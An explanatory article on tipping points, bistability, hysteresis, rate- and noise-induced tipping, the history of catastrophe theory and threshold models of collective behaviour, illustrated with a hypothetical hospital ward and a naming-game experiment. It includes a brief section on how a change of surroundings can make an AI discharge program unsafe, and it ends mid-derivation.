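# Tipping points and regime change in socio-technical systems

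## What a regime, a tipping point and a socio-technical system are

A socio-technical system, such as a power grid, stock market or hospital, is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that together do a job. Such a system usually runs much the same way from month to month, and small upsets die away. Occasionally it changes to a quite different way of working and stays there, even after the cause has gone. The theory of tipping points is meant to explain these changes. It has roots in mathematics, ecology and the study of segregated neighbourhoods, and researchers have since applied it to the climate, financial markets and politics.

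### A hospital ward that fills up

An imaginary hospital ward with 32 beds can show most of the basic ideas. Five patients arrive on an average day and each stays about four days, so the ward usually holds about 20. If a few more arrive, more are soon ready to leave, and the number falls back. But above 24 patients, nurses spend so much of the day answering calls and looking for equipment that test results and discharge papers wait, and each extra patient lowers the number who go home each day. Staff discharge six patients a day when the ward holds 24, five when it holds 28, and four when all 32 beds are full and new arrivals have to go elsewhere.

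A regime is a way of working that a system returns to after small disturbances. This ward has two. In the calm regime, patients fill about 20 beds, and five arrive and five leave each day. In the crowded regime, all 32 beds are full and only four patients leave each day. A system that can have two regimes under the same outside conditions is bistable, and the regime it settles into depends on its starting state. With five arrivals a day, any count below 28 falls back to 20 and any count above 28 rises to 32. The counts below 28 form the calm regime's basin of attraction, which is the set of states from which the system returns to that regime.

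Balancing feedback counteracts a change, as when the ward discharges more patients because it has more of them. Reinforcing feedback amplifies a change, as when crowding slows discharges, which adds to the crowding. Above 28 patients, the reinforcing feedback is stronger, and the ward fills without any further push.

Resilience is the size of disturbance that a system can absorb without leaving its regime, here eight extra patients. (Usage varies. Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023), in *Key concepts*, a chapter of a report on global tipping points, note that quantitative work often measures resilience by the speed of recovery instead.) It shrinks as arrivals rise:

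| Arrivals per day | Patients in the calm regime | Count above which the ward fills up | Extra patients it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| 5.5 | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| 5.75 | 23 | 25 | 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The arrival rate is the control parameter, a slowly changing condition that determines which regimes are possible. Beyond six arrivals a day, the calm regime no longer exists. Temperature plays the same role in certain metals, which become magnetic when they cool below a critical value (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026, *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*). A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback carries it into another regime, and that lasting move is a regime change. By that definition the ward has two tipping points: six arrivals a day and, while arrivals stay at five, a count of 28 patients. Mathematicians distinguish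 between the two. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2025) reserves "tipping point" for the critical value of the control parameter and calls the border between two basins a threshold, though it notes that most people use the words interchangeably.

Suppose arrivals now drop back to five a day. The full ward still discharges only four, so it stays full. Arrivals have to fall below four before it begins to empty, even though the ward was stable at nearly six when arrivals were rising. This dependence on history is called hysteresis, and it means that restoring the old conditions does not by itself restore the old regime. A manager can restore it faster by moving five patients to another ward. That puts the count at 27, inside the old basin, and the staff can bring it down the rest of the way.

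A ward can reach a tipping point through drift, a slow movement of conditions or practices toward a limit, as when an ageing population adds a few arrivals each year. It can also reach one through a step change, a sudden and lasting change in conditions, as when a neighbouring hospital closes and arrivals immediately jump to seven a day. Drift leaves time for an early warning signal, a statistical sign that a regime is losing resilience. At five arrivals a day, a surplus of three patients initially clears at a rate of 0.75 patients a day. At 5.5 arrivals, the same surplus initially clears at 0.25 a day, and a careful manager might notice that the ward is taking longer to recover from bad weekends.

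A cascade is a chain in which each failure or change of behaviour sets off further ones. For example, when a ward is full, patients back up into the emergency department, ambulances queue outside, and crews drive to the next hospital, which then fills too. Critical mass is the smallest share of committed members that can overturn a group's convention. If every nurse leaves discharge papers until the afternoon because everyone else does, a few who insist on doing them in the morning may change nothing, but with a few more, the whole staff may switch.

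Lenton and colleagues define a socio-technical tipping point as one that arises from the interaction of social and technological parts and would not occur in either alone. The ward fits this definition because its spiral requires both overworked staff and a limited stock of beds and equipment, though the staff need not be unusual or the equipment faulty.

### Changes that are easy to mistake for tipping

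Steady proportional change is the simplest case. On the calm ward, each extra daily arrival adds about four patients, and taking it away removes them. Arctic summer sea ice is a real example, although it was the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed in print. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that the ice area shrinks in proportion to warming and that the loss seems neither self-amplifying nor irreversible.

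A large shock may also leave the regime intact. If a coach crash brings six extra patients in one night, the ward goes from 20 patients to 26 and is back near 20 within two weeks, though ten extra patients would push it into a different regime.

Drift is harder to judge before it reaches a tipping point, because everything still works. When arrivals have risen gradually from 5 to 5.75 a day, the ward holds 23 patients and still recovers from a busy night. It has not tipped, but it has lost three quarters of its resilience, and a count of occupied beds would barely show the loss.

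Speed and permanence alone are poor evidence of tipping, because a change can have both without self-sustaining feedback. When a hospital switches from paper to electronic records on a set day, almost everything changes that day and the change lasts. But each department switches because managers ordered it to, not because another department had already done so.

### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

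*Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) traces the mathematics of tipping points to the 1880s, and in particular to Henri Poincaré's work on bifurcations, the points at which a small change in conditions alters the kind of behaviour a system can show. The phrase "tipping point" entered social science in 1957 with Morton Grodzins, who studied racial segregation in American cities. He described neighbourhoods that "tipped" from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share of residents passed some level and the remaining white families left. The economist Thomas Schelling turned the idea into a formal model in 1971. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used individual thresholds to explain why people join a riot, though he did not call this tipping. Kopp and colleagues note that later data have put the neighbourhood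 model in dispute.

Ecologists arrived at a similar idea in a different way. In 1973 C. S. Holling argued that an ecosystem can have several steady states and that its resilience determines how likely it is to move between them. According to Rocha and colleagues, this was radical because most ecologists then believed that nature recovers from disturbance toward one predetermined end state. Shallow lakes became the standard example. Fertiliser running off the land feeds algae, which cloud the water, and the plants on the lake bed die from lack of light. Those plants had held down the sediment and competed with the algae, so their loss makes the water even cloudier. To clear the lake again, people usually have to cut the inflow of nutrients far below the level at which the water became cloudy. Ecologists called such changes regime shifts.

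Climate scientists adopted the phrase "tipping point" late, and partly from a bestseller. Malcolm Gladwell, who had met the idea in epidemiology, published *The Tipping Point* in 2000. Grist, an American environmental magazine, quotes him as recalling that he thought, "what if everything has a tipping point?" In 2005 the climate scientist James Hansen warned of climate tipping points in a lecture to the American Geophysical Union. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and co-authors published a widely cited survey of the parts of the climate system that might tip. They acknowledged that few cases had been convincingly established, and justified the survey on openly political as well as scientific grounds, citing the demand for binding temperature targets.

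Terms changed meaning as they moved between fields. Krueger and colleagues observe that physicists use "critical" to mean long-range correlation and extreme sensitivity near a transition, which may involve no jump. In ecology, a "critical transition" usually means an abrupt shift that is hard to undo.

### The dispute over the term

Milkoreit and colleagues read 71 papers closely to learn what scholars meant by a tipping point. They found 23 distinct features in the definitions, with no clear pattern by discipline. Use of the term was loosest in the social sciences. Seven social science papers mentioned bifurcation, mostly as a metaphor, and none used the mathematics. It was often unclear whether the societies studied had any specific stable states, and some of the changes were reversible, as when fashions return or revolutions fail. A group of mostly early-career resilience researchers chose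 the papers, so the counts are a rough guide to social science as a whole. The criticism of loose use doesn't depend on the counts, however, because a paper that doesn't identify the two regimes can't show that a system moved between them.

Milkoreit and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of "tipping point". Kopp and colleagues doubt that any definition will make the term useful. It now covers the collapse of ocean currents, falling clean-energy prices, the loss of social cohesion and food waste, and they see little to learn from such a broad concept. The traits grouped under the term also do not always occur together. Ice-sheet loss, for example, amplifies itself and is irreversible, but it is not abrupt on any human timescale. The word "point" also implies a definite threshold, which may not exist. In some climate models, the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water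 north, collapses in one run and continues in another under identical greenhouse-gas emissions.

Their objection is stronger for societies. Large social changes that look sudden have often built up over decades, so crediting the last event misreads the history. Talk of tipping also makes the outcome sound inevitable while people are still fighting over it. They would prefer researchers to report abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately.

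Lenton told Grist that this misrepresents the efforts already made to clarify the term, and that tipping points are "real and are well established in both climate and social systems". Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, including Lenton and Milkoreit, gave a fuller reply in 2026 in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They require three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. A change that lacks one of them may be important but is not tipping in the strict sense. They also define the threshold as a surface across many conditions instead of a single number. The Amazon forest might survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but collapse after losing a fifth under another. Random disturbances can also tip a system, which would explain why some identical model runs end differently.

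This answers the complaint about the word "point" fairly well, but a threshold that moves whenever anything else does is much harder to test. The three properties also leave room for judgement. Abrams and colleagues exclude smartphones because they lack a sharp threshold, yet include electric cars because their adoption follows an S-shaped curve, even though smartphones spread along much the same kind of curve. They also rate thresholds as weakest in social systems, because people can see one coming and shift it. Hodbod, Milkoreit and Baggio had a similar difficulty when they studied changes in the food system around the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Good social data over long periods were scarce, and they raise the possibility that processes driven by people's values tend to curb abrupt change. The manager of the imaginary ward, for example, could turn patients away at 26.

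So the critics have a strong case against careless use of the term, but a weaker one against the idea itself where someone can identify the regimes and the feedback. From here on, "tipping point" refers to change that meets three conditions, which *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) distils from the 2018 review: nonlinearity, meaning the change is out of proportion to its trigger; reinforcing feedback that drives the change; and limited reversibility. The change need not be fast, and the new regime may be better or worse than the old one.

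### How a change of surroundings can make an aligned AI system unsafe

An aligned AI system is one that behaves as its developers and users intend under the conditions of its training and testing. An environment shift is a change in the system's surroundings that takes it outside those conditions. A regime change in the organisation or society that uses the system can cause such a shift. Abrams and colleagues note that, with thresholds in general, a setting that is safe today can become dangerous because other conditions have changed. Suppose the ward uses an AI program to recommend which patients can go home. The program could become unsafe in three ways.

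The same behaviour can have new effects. District nurses might, for example, visit discharged patients and catch the program's occasional mistakes. If a budget cut ends the visits, the same recommendations will start to do harm, but a test of the program alone would find no difference.

New inputs can produce new behaviour. During an epidemic of a disease that was not in its training data, the program may recommend kinds of discharge that its developers never saw it recommend.

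Interaction with other systems can also produce new behaviour. Neighbouring hospitals install programs of their own, each program responds to the beds the others have just freed, and together they move patients around in a pattern that none of them showed in testing.

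## How a stable state ends: the mathematical theory

An epidemic or a neighbouring hospital's new software may disrupt a ward for a week or change it permanently. Mathematicians study the difference using equations they can solve by hand. One of the simplest has two regimes, a threshold between them, and hysteresis.

### One equation with two regimes

The equation is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, expressed as a single number. For the ward, it could represent crowding, with calm near −1 and crowded near +1. The rate at which x changes over time t is dx/dt, so x rises when dx/dt is positive, falls when it is negative and stays constant when it is zero. The control parameter r is a steady push from outside, such as extra arrivals. The term x on the right is reinforcing feedback because it pushes the state further from zero, whether x is positive or negative. The term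 −x³ is balancing feedback. It has little effect when x is near zero, but it outgrows the other terms when x is far from zero and so keeps x from growing without limit. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has fitted this equation to a ward.

When r is 0, the state rests where x − x³ = 0, which is at −1, 0 and +1. The points −1 and +1 are stable because the state returns to them after a small push. At x = −0.9, dx/dt is −0.17, so the state falls back to −1, and at x = −1.1, dx/dt is +0.23, so it rises back to −1. The same happens around +1. The point 0 is unstable. At x = 0.1, dx/dt is about +0.1, so the state moves further from 0, which is the threshold between the basins of attraction of −1 and +1.

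As the upward push r rises slowly, the lower stable state moves up and the threshold moves down until they meet. This happens where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², equals zero, which on the lower side is x = −1/√3, or about −0.577. Substituting this into the equilibrium condition r = x³ − x gives r = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value the lower state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper state at about 1.15. Mathematicians call this meeting a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same equation to explain tipping in the climate in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*.

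Lowering r again does not reverse the jump. The upper state is at x = 1.13 when r returns to 0.3 and at x = 1 when r returns to 0. It disappears only when r falls below −0.385, and x then drops to about −1.15. The system is bistable between the two folds, and its hysteresis follows from the equation.

The stronger the reinforcing feedback, the wider the bistable range. If the middle term is bx instead of x, the folds lie at ±2(b/3)^(3/2). Reducing b from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to ±0.136. When b is zero or negative, there are no folds, and x rises and falls smoothly with r. A manager who weakens the feedback, perhaps by having one nurse handle only discharge papers, could in principle remove the tipping point rather than have to avoid it.

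### How drift and shocks combine

It helps to picture the state as a ball in a landscape so sticky that the ball has no momentum and simply creeps downhill. The height of the landscape, or potential, is V(x) = −rx − x²/2 + x⁴/4. Each stable state is the bottom of a valley, the threshold is the top of the hill between them, and the barrier is the climb from the valley floor to the hilltop. As r drifts upward, the lower valley gets both narrower and shallower:

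| r | Lower stable state | Threshold | Distance between them | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.10 | 0.84 | 0.158 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 0.082 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.025 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.3 the system has not tipped, and its resting state has moved only from −1 to −0.79. But the distance to the threshold has fallen by more than half and the barrier by nine tenths. Near the fold, the distance shrinks with the square root of the remaining margin in r, while the barrier shrinks with the margin raised to the power 3/2, which is why the barrier goes so much faster. (Recovery slows as well, as it did on the ward.)

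Suppose a single shock adds 0.6 to x. At r = 0, it moves the state from −1 to −0.4, which is still below the threshold, and the state returns to −1. At r = 0.3, the same shock moves the state from −0.79 to −0.19, past the threshold at −0.34, and the state continues to the upper regime. An investigator who looked only at the shock would find nothing unusual, because the system had already survived the same shock at r = 0.

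Many disturbances are not single shocks but a stream of small random ones. Each is far too weak to carry the state over the barrier, but occasionally enough of them push in the same direction. Chemists were the first to need a formula for this, because molecules have to cross an energy barrier before they react. *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of the mathematics, follows the idea from van 't Hoff and Arrhenius to Eyring and Kramers, who worked out the factor in front of the exponential. For one variable the average waiting time T is

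T ≈ [2π / √(k₁k₂)] × exp(ΔV / D)

ΔV is the barrier and D is the strength of the noise (half the variance that the noise adds per unit of time). k₁ is the rate at which small disturbances die out at the stable state, and k₂ is the rate at which they grow at the threshold.

Making the barrier ten times lower divides the exponent by ten, which shortens the wait by much more than a factor of ten. With D = 0.01, x wanders by about 0.07 around its resting state at −1. When r is 0, the exponent is 25 and the average wait is about 320 billion time units. When r is 0.3, the exponent is 2.5 and the wait is about 100. If one time unit were a day, the wait would drop from almost 900 million years to a little over three months.

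Neither figure is very reliable as a forecast. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) explains that the exponential dependence holds when noise is weak compared with the barrier, which is only roughly true at r = 0.3. The formula also assumes that the pushes are small, independent and equally strong at all times. A coach crash violates these assumptions, and a ward will certainly have to deal with one within 900 million years. The formula is still right that a modest drift can make a system likely to tip soon under noise that would practically never have tipped it before.

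### A slow ramp, a permanent step and a temporary kick

If r rises slowly from 0 to 0.4, the state x follows the lower valley until r passes 0.385. Before then, someone who notices the drift can lower r again, and x will retrace its path.

A permanent step from r = 0 to r = 0.3 does not tip the system. The state starts at −1, below the new threshold of −0.34, and x settles at −0.79. The step still does harm, because x stays there, with a barrier only a tenth as high as before, for as long as the new conditions last. A step to r = 0.4 does tip the system, because no lower stable state remains. The climb takes nearly 20 time units, because x moves slowly through a bottleneck around x = −0.58, where the right-hand side of the equation is only 0.015.

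A temporary kick moves x but leaves r alone. The conditions afterwards are exactly what they were before, which makes the change easy to misread. If the kick of 0.6 at r = 0.3 has carried the system into the upper regime, there is no changed condition to reverse. As on the full ward, returning to the lower regime requires either pushing r below −0.385 or knocking x back across the threshold. At r = 0.3, the second option takes a downward kick of almost 1.5, more than twice the size of the original kick.

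The speed at which r rises does not affect whether this system tips, as long as r stays below 0.385. The lower stable state always lies below −0.58 and the threshold always lies above that value, so even after a sudden rise in r, the old stable state is inside the new one's basin. In other systems, the speed of the change can affect whether they tip.

### Bifurcation, noise and rate

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts tipping by its cause. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a changing condition destroys the stable state or makes it unstable, as when r passes 0.385. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations carry the system out of a basin that still exists. In rate-induced tipping, the stable state exists throughout but moves too fast for the system to follow.

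A stable state can end in all three ways in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, which balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat and includes the reflection of light by ice. Slowly weakening the sunlight removed the warm state. With conditions fixed, noise alone could push the planet out of it. Without noise, the planet could also leave the warm state if the relation between reflection and temperature shifted too fast, even though a warm state existed at every moment. When the parameter that sets the speed of this shift was 0.18 per year, the temperature recovered, but at 0.19 it ran away.

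Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, add shock-induced tipping, in which one large disturbance is enough to tip the system. They expect most real cases to combine several mechanisms. The kick at r = 0.3 is an example, because neither the drift nor the shock would have tipped the system alone.

Rate-induced tipping is the least intuitive of these, but Ashwin and colleagues give an example that needs only a few lines of algebra:

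dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here μ is a fixed positive number and λ is an external condition. If λ stays constant, the state can rest where x + λ is either −√μ or +√μ. The lower resting point is stable and the upper one is the threshold. Changing λ shifts both equally, so they stay 2√μ apart, the barrier between them never shrinks, and no value of λ by itself makes the lower one unstable.

Now let λ grow at a constant rate ρ, and let y = x + λ measure the position of the system relative to its moving landscape. Since y changes both because x does and because λ does,

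dy/dt = y² − μ + ρ

When ρ is smaller than μ, the system settles at y = −√(μ − ρ), trailing its moving stable state by a constant distance. During the ramp, the threshold is at y = +√(μ − ρ). With μ = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the settling point and the threshold are 1 apart, compared with 2 at ρ = 0, so the system keeps up but can absorb only half as large a shock. The two points meet at ρ = μ. When ρ exceeds μ, the right-hand side is positive for every y, and y grows without bound. The algebra is that of a fold, but here the stable state still exists and the system can no longer keep up with it.

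The ramp must also last long enough for the system to cross the threshold. With μ = 1 and ρ = 1.1, a system that starts at rest takes about 8 time units to reach the threshold for constant λ, while λ rises by nearly 9. If λ stops growing before then, the system returns to its stable state. A sudden jump in λ would tip the system if it were larger than 2. A system already disturbed toward the threshold reaches it sooner and can tip at a lower rate. Starting from y = 0.5, it tips at any rate above 0.75.

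*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) describes such tipping as a failure to adapt. In its model of plants and grazing animals, the animals thrive when plant growth speeds up gradually. When it speeds up too fast, the plants outgrow the grazing. Tall plants are poorer food, and animals such as rabbits avoid dense growth for fear of predators, so the animals eat less, their numbers fall and the plants grow taller still. Eventually the animals die out, although they could have lived with the final growth rate had it arrived slowly. Hospital staff might face a similar problem with software. They could learn to use any version safely, but if new versions come too fast, dealing with mistakes takes up the time they would have spent on training.

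Mathematicians still disagree about how to define rate-induced tipping. Under the usual definition, a system tips if it fails to end up at its moving stable state once the change is over, which assumes that conditions level off. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, object that this leaves out systems in which the change never ends. In the ramp above, for example, the system always lags behind its stable state, even at safe speeds, so a failure to catch up doesn't show that it has tipped. They propose checking instead whether neighbouring paths still converge on a common one. In this example, the paths stop converging exactly when ρ reaches μ.

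### Why a brief overshoot can be harmless

When the control parameter crosses a threshold, the system starts moving toward the other regime, but the transition takes time. In the cubic equation, r can jump from 0 to 0.4, stay there for about 17 time units and jump back without tipping the system. When r returns to 0, x has moved slowly through the bottleneck but is still below 0, the threshold in x for r = 0.

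The ward behaves in the same way. Its calm regime ends at six arrivals a day. If arrivals jump to seven, the count starts rising from 20 but takes about five and a half days to reach 28. The ward recovers without help if arrivals fall back to five before then, but it fills up if they fall back a day later.

When conditions rise and fall smoothly, the limit is tighter, because r then also lingers near the fold, where recovery is weak. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived it. A slow overshoot is safe if

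d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is the furthest the parameter goes beyond the threshold, and t is the time it spends there. The number d depends on the system and equals the square of the recovery rate, divided by the distance to the threshold, with both measured just before the threshold. For the cubic equation, d is about 6.9. If r peaks at 0.4, it can then safely stay beyond the threshold for about 12 time units. If it peaks four times as far beyond the threshold, it can safely stay there for about 6.

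Ritchie and colleagues applied the rule to a simplified model of the Indian summer monsoon. Warm land draws moist wind from the sea, the moisture falls as rain, and the heat released by condensation warms the land further. Haze weakens this loop by reflecting more sunlight. The model's monsoon shuts down if the reflected share of sunlight stays above about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. But it can survive about 30 years above that limit if the excess peaks at 0.005, and about 15 years if it peaks at 0.02. They offer these figures to illustrate the rule, not to guide policy.

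*Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the rule holds only for shallow overshoots. For deeper ones the permitted time falls faster, so going four times as far can leave as little as a quarter of the time instead of half. Noise also makes the limit less sharp. In the simulations of *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026), random disturbances tip some of the runs that pass close to the boundary but not others. Coupling to another system can also cause an overshoot, and *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) works out when a fast system survives one caused by its coupling to a slower system.

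Reversing a change in conditions is not always safe, either. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek identify points of no return, after which a reversal comes too late to prevent tipping. They also find cases in which the system would have survived the original change, but the reversal tips it. This can happen because the reversal is also a change in conditions, and its speed can cause tipping.

### How far the equations reach

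One variable can be enough to describe even a hospital near a fold, because a system with many variables slows down in only one direction as it approaches an ordinary fold. Everything else settles quickly, leaving an equation with the same shape as the cubic has near −0.58. Ritchie and colleagues rely on this when they reduce their two-variable monsoon model to one variable.

However, the argument holds only near the fold. It can't be used to predict where the system will settle, or to locate the edge of the basin while the fold is still far off. The landscape picture also usually fails in systems with many variables, because no single height function describes the motion. Hastings and colleagues discuss substitutes based on the response to noise, and point out that the edge of a basin can be so intricate that nearby starting points lead to different outcomes. If the regime oscillates or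 is chaotic, a range of probabilities can replace the single sharp critical rate.

The more basic assumption is that the feedback is known. Every number so far came from an equation given in advance. An analyst who sees only an abrupt change in a hospital, market or town can always draw a folded curve through the states before and after it, and the curve will look like an explanation even though the analyst has no evidence of the feedback.

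### The rise and fall of catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom classified the ways in which the resting states of a system with a potential can appear and vanish as conditions change. For up to four control parameters, there are only seven basic forms, which he called elementary catastrophes. The simplest is the fold, and the next is the cusp, which is the cubic equation with both r and the feedback strength b free to vary. The mathematics was sound, but its applications caused trouble. In the 1970s, Thom's British colleague Christopher Zeeman and many others applied it to stock market crashes, wars, the growth of medieval cities and the formation of slums. According to a popular history from the National Academies, some enthusiasts expected to predict the exact moment of the next crash or civil war.

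Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, recounts one of the most criticised cases, Zeeman's model of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree prison in England. Zeeman used a cusp with two control parameters, alienation and tension. He measured alienation by adding up punishments and segregations, and tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. He then read a folded surface into a scatter of points, although nothing known about prisons required those measures or that surface.

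In 1977, the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann argued that many social applications of catastrophe theory were either too vague to be useful or assigned numbers to things without justification. Their companion paper, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), examined a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman. They concluded that the model's catastrophes, which were supposed to explain sudden changes in behaviour, only restated that such changes occur. A further, mathematical objection was that Thom's classification requires a potential, which few social systems can be shown to have, and does not allow time to serve as a control parameter, though many applications used it as one.

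Catastrophe theory had defenders, including Berry (1977) in *In support of catastrophe theory*, and its critics accepted its use in physics and engineering, where the equations follow from known laws. Sussmann and Zahler went too far in arguing that data can never confirm the surface's overall shape because some surface will fit any set of points. As Rosser replies, that would rule out nearly all nonlinear statistics. But Thom came to accept the critics' central complaint, writing in 1983 that the criticism of the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded". He defended the theory as a way of classifying analogous situations. Economists dropped the theory almost entirely. Rosser thinks they overreacted, and cites a fold model of Great Lakes trout used to study how large a catch the fishery could sustain without collapsing.

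Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, warn that the theory of tipping points could go the same way as catastrophe theory, since it rests on closely related mathematics and its vocabulary has spread just as freely. But unlike catastrophe theory, it treats time explicitly, so it can deal with rates, noise and overshoots, and it does not need a potential. It also makes quantitative predictions that can be proved wrong. If a system stays past its threshold for longer than the inverse-square rule allows and still recovers, researchers have misjudged either the system or the conditions for the rule.

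Börner and Dijkstra add a test for whether a system has tipped. An analyst fits a linear model, in which the response is proportional to the push, though it may lag behind or oscillate. The system has tipped only if this model works before the transition, fails persistently during and after it, and works again once recalibrated to the new regime. The analyst must also trace the failure to a specific reinforcing feedback. Börner and Dijkstra applied the test to a detailed climate model's simulations of the Atlantic overturning circulation. A linear model fitted to a run with moderate emissions described that run well. Under high emissions, the circulation weakened by over 5 million cubic metres of water a second more than the same linear model predicted, and it stayed weak. A known feedback involving salt can account for the difference.

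This standard is much harder to meet than drawing a fold through two states, and the prison model would have failed it because its feedback had not been established. But the result depends on which linear model is used. In a second set of simulations, a model that allowed only for oscillations over decades misclassified some runs, and Börner and Dijkstra had to allow for oscillations over centuries to classify them correctly. Their definition also counts some reversible changes as tipping, so it is broader than one that requires limited reversibility. They leave open how the test would apply to socio-technical systems, which adapt. On a ward, for example, staff can change how they discharge patients while the analyst is still estimating the curve, after which the old equation no longer describes the ward.

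## Thresholds in groups of people: models and laboratory tests

The cubic equation represents a whole ward or town as a single number. Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter instead modeled individuals who watch one another before acting, and showed how their separate decisions can produce a tipping point.

Schelling's model, like an earlier one by Sakoda, puts two kinds of household on a checkerboard. A household moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Each move changes the mix in both the old and new neighbourhoods, which can push other households past their limits. As Krueger and colleagues explain, the board can segregate even if every household likes a mixed area and only objects to being in the minority. The tipping point depends on how tolerance varies, the starting mix and the rules for moving, as well as on average tolerance. Critics object that the model leaves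 out wealth, power and the housing laws that kept Black families out of white areas, and statisticians have found that thresholds in real neighbourhoods differ from city to city. The model shows that mild preferences could segregate a city, but not that they caused the segregation of American cities.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) applied Schelling's idea of a threshold to any choice between two actions. A person's threshold for joining a riot is the number of others who must already be rioting before they join. Someone with little to lose has a low threshold, and someone who fears arrest has a high one.

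Imagine 100 people in a square, one with threshold 0, one with threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, making two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2. The chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

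The second crowd is also bistable, since a single visitor who breaks another window would take it from one rioter to 100.

If s is the share of people now rioting, the share rioting at the next step is F(s), the proportion whose thresholds are at or below s. The crowd comes to rest where F(s) = s. Granovetter used thresholds that follow a bell curve, kept the average at 25 and varied only the standard deviation. The riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 12.5. At about 12.2, the low resting point disappears in a fold like the one in the cubic equation, with the standard deviation as the control parameter.

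Chance can also decide the outcome. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. About half of those crowds will produce no rioters or just one, because they include no one with a threshold of 0% or no one with a threshold of 1%. Two cities with the same mix of residents could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

Friendship also affects whether people join. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters in a crowd of 100 would stay out. But if 20 of the crowd are friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and friends count double, the perceived share of rioters is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. In Granovetter's simulations, friendships rarely raised the second crowd's riot above five or ten people. They usually reduced the first crowd's riot from 100 people to one, because they broke the chain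 of people joining.

Real people follow their thresholds less exactly than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or holding back too long, with an average error rate of about 3% in one version. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a gap in the thresholds no longer stops the chain if someone occasionally joins early. Such errors can even start a riot in a crowd that has too few instigators. The extreme sensitivity to one person therefore comes partly from Granovetter's assumption that everyone follows a threshold perfectly. The warning about preferences still holds, since if 100 people would each join as soon as one other person did, and all of them followed their thresholds exactly, nobody would ever start.

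### A naming game with planted dissenters

Granovetter's paper contained no experiment. Forty years later, *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn a convention and how large that minority has to be.

The experimenters recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, a computer paired the players at random and each typed a name for the face. Each player earned 10 cents if the pair's names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, according to *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how many others were in the group. Even so, every group soon settled on one name.

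At that point, confederates of the researchers began typing a different name and never gave it up. They made up between 15% and 35% of a group. In the five groups where they made up less than 25% (21% at most), the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where the confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players adopted it. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the minority that failed.

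Ten groups are too few to locate a threshold precisely, and none of them had a minority between 21% and 25%. The figure is more credible because Centola and colleagues had predicted it, using a model in which each player remembers the last M names that partners used and types the most common one. Earlier experiments suggested an M of about 12, and simulations with that value gave a threshold of 24.2% in large groups. The same rule also predicted about 80% of the individual choices.

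It is odd at first sight that a quarter is enough, since a player gains by switching only when more than half of the others use the new name. The answer lies in the short memory. Let c be the committed share and h the share of all answers that use the new name. A player who remembers only a few answers will sometimes, by luck, have heard the new name in most of them. If G(h) is the probability of that, with ties counted as half, the group comes to rest where

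h = c + (1 − c) × G(h)

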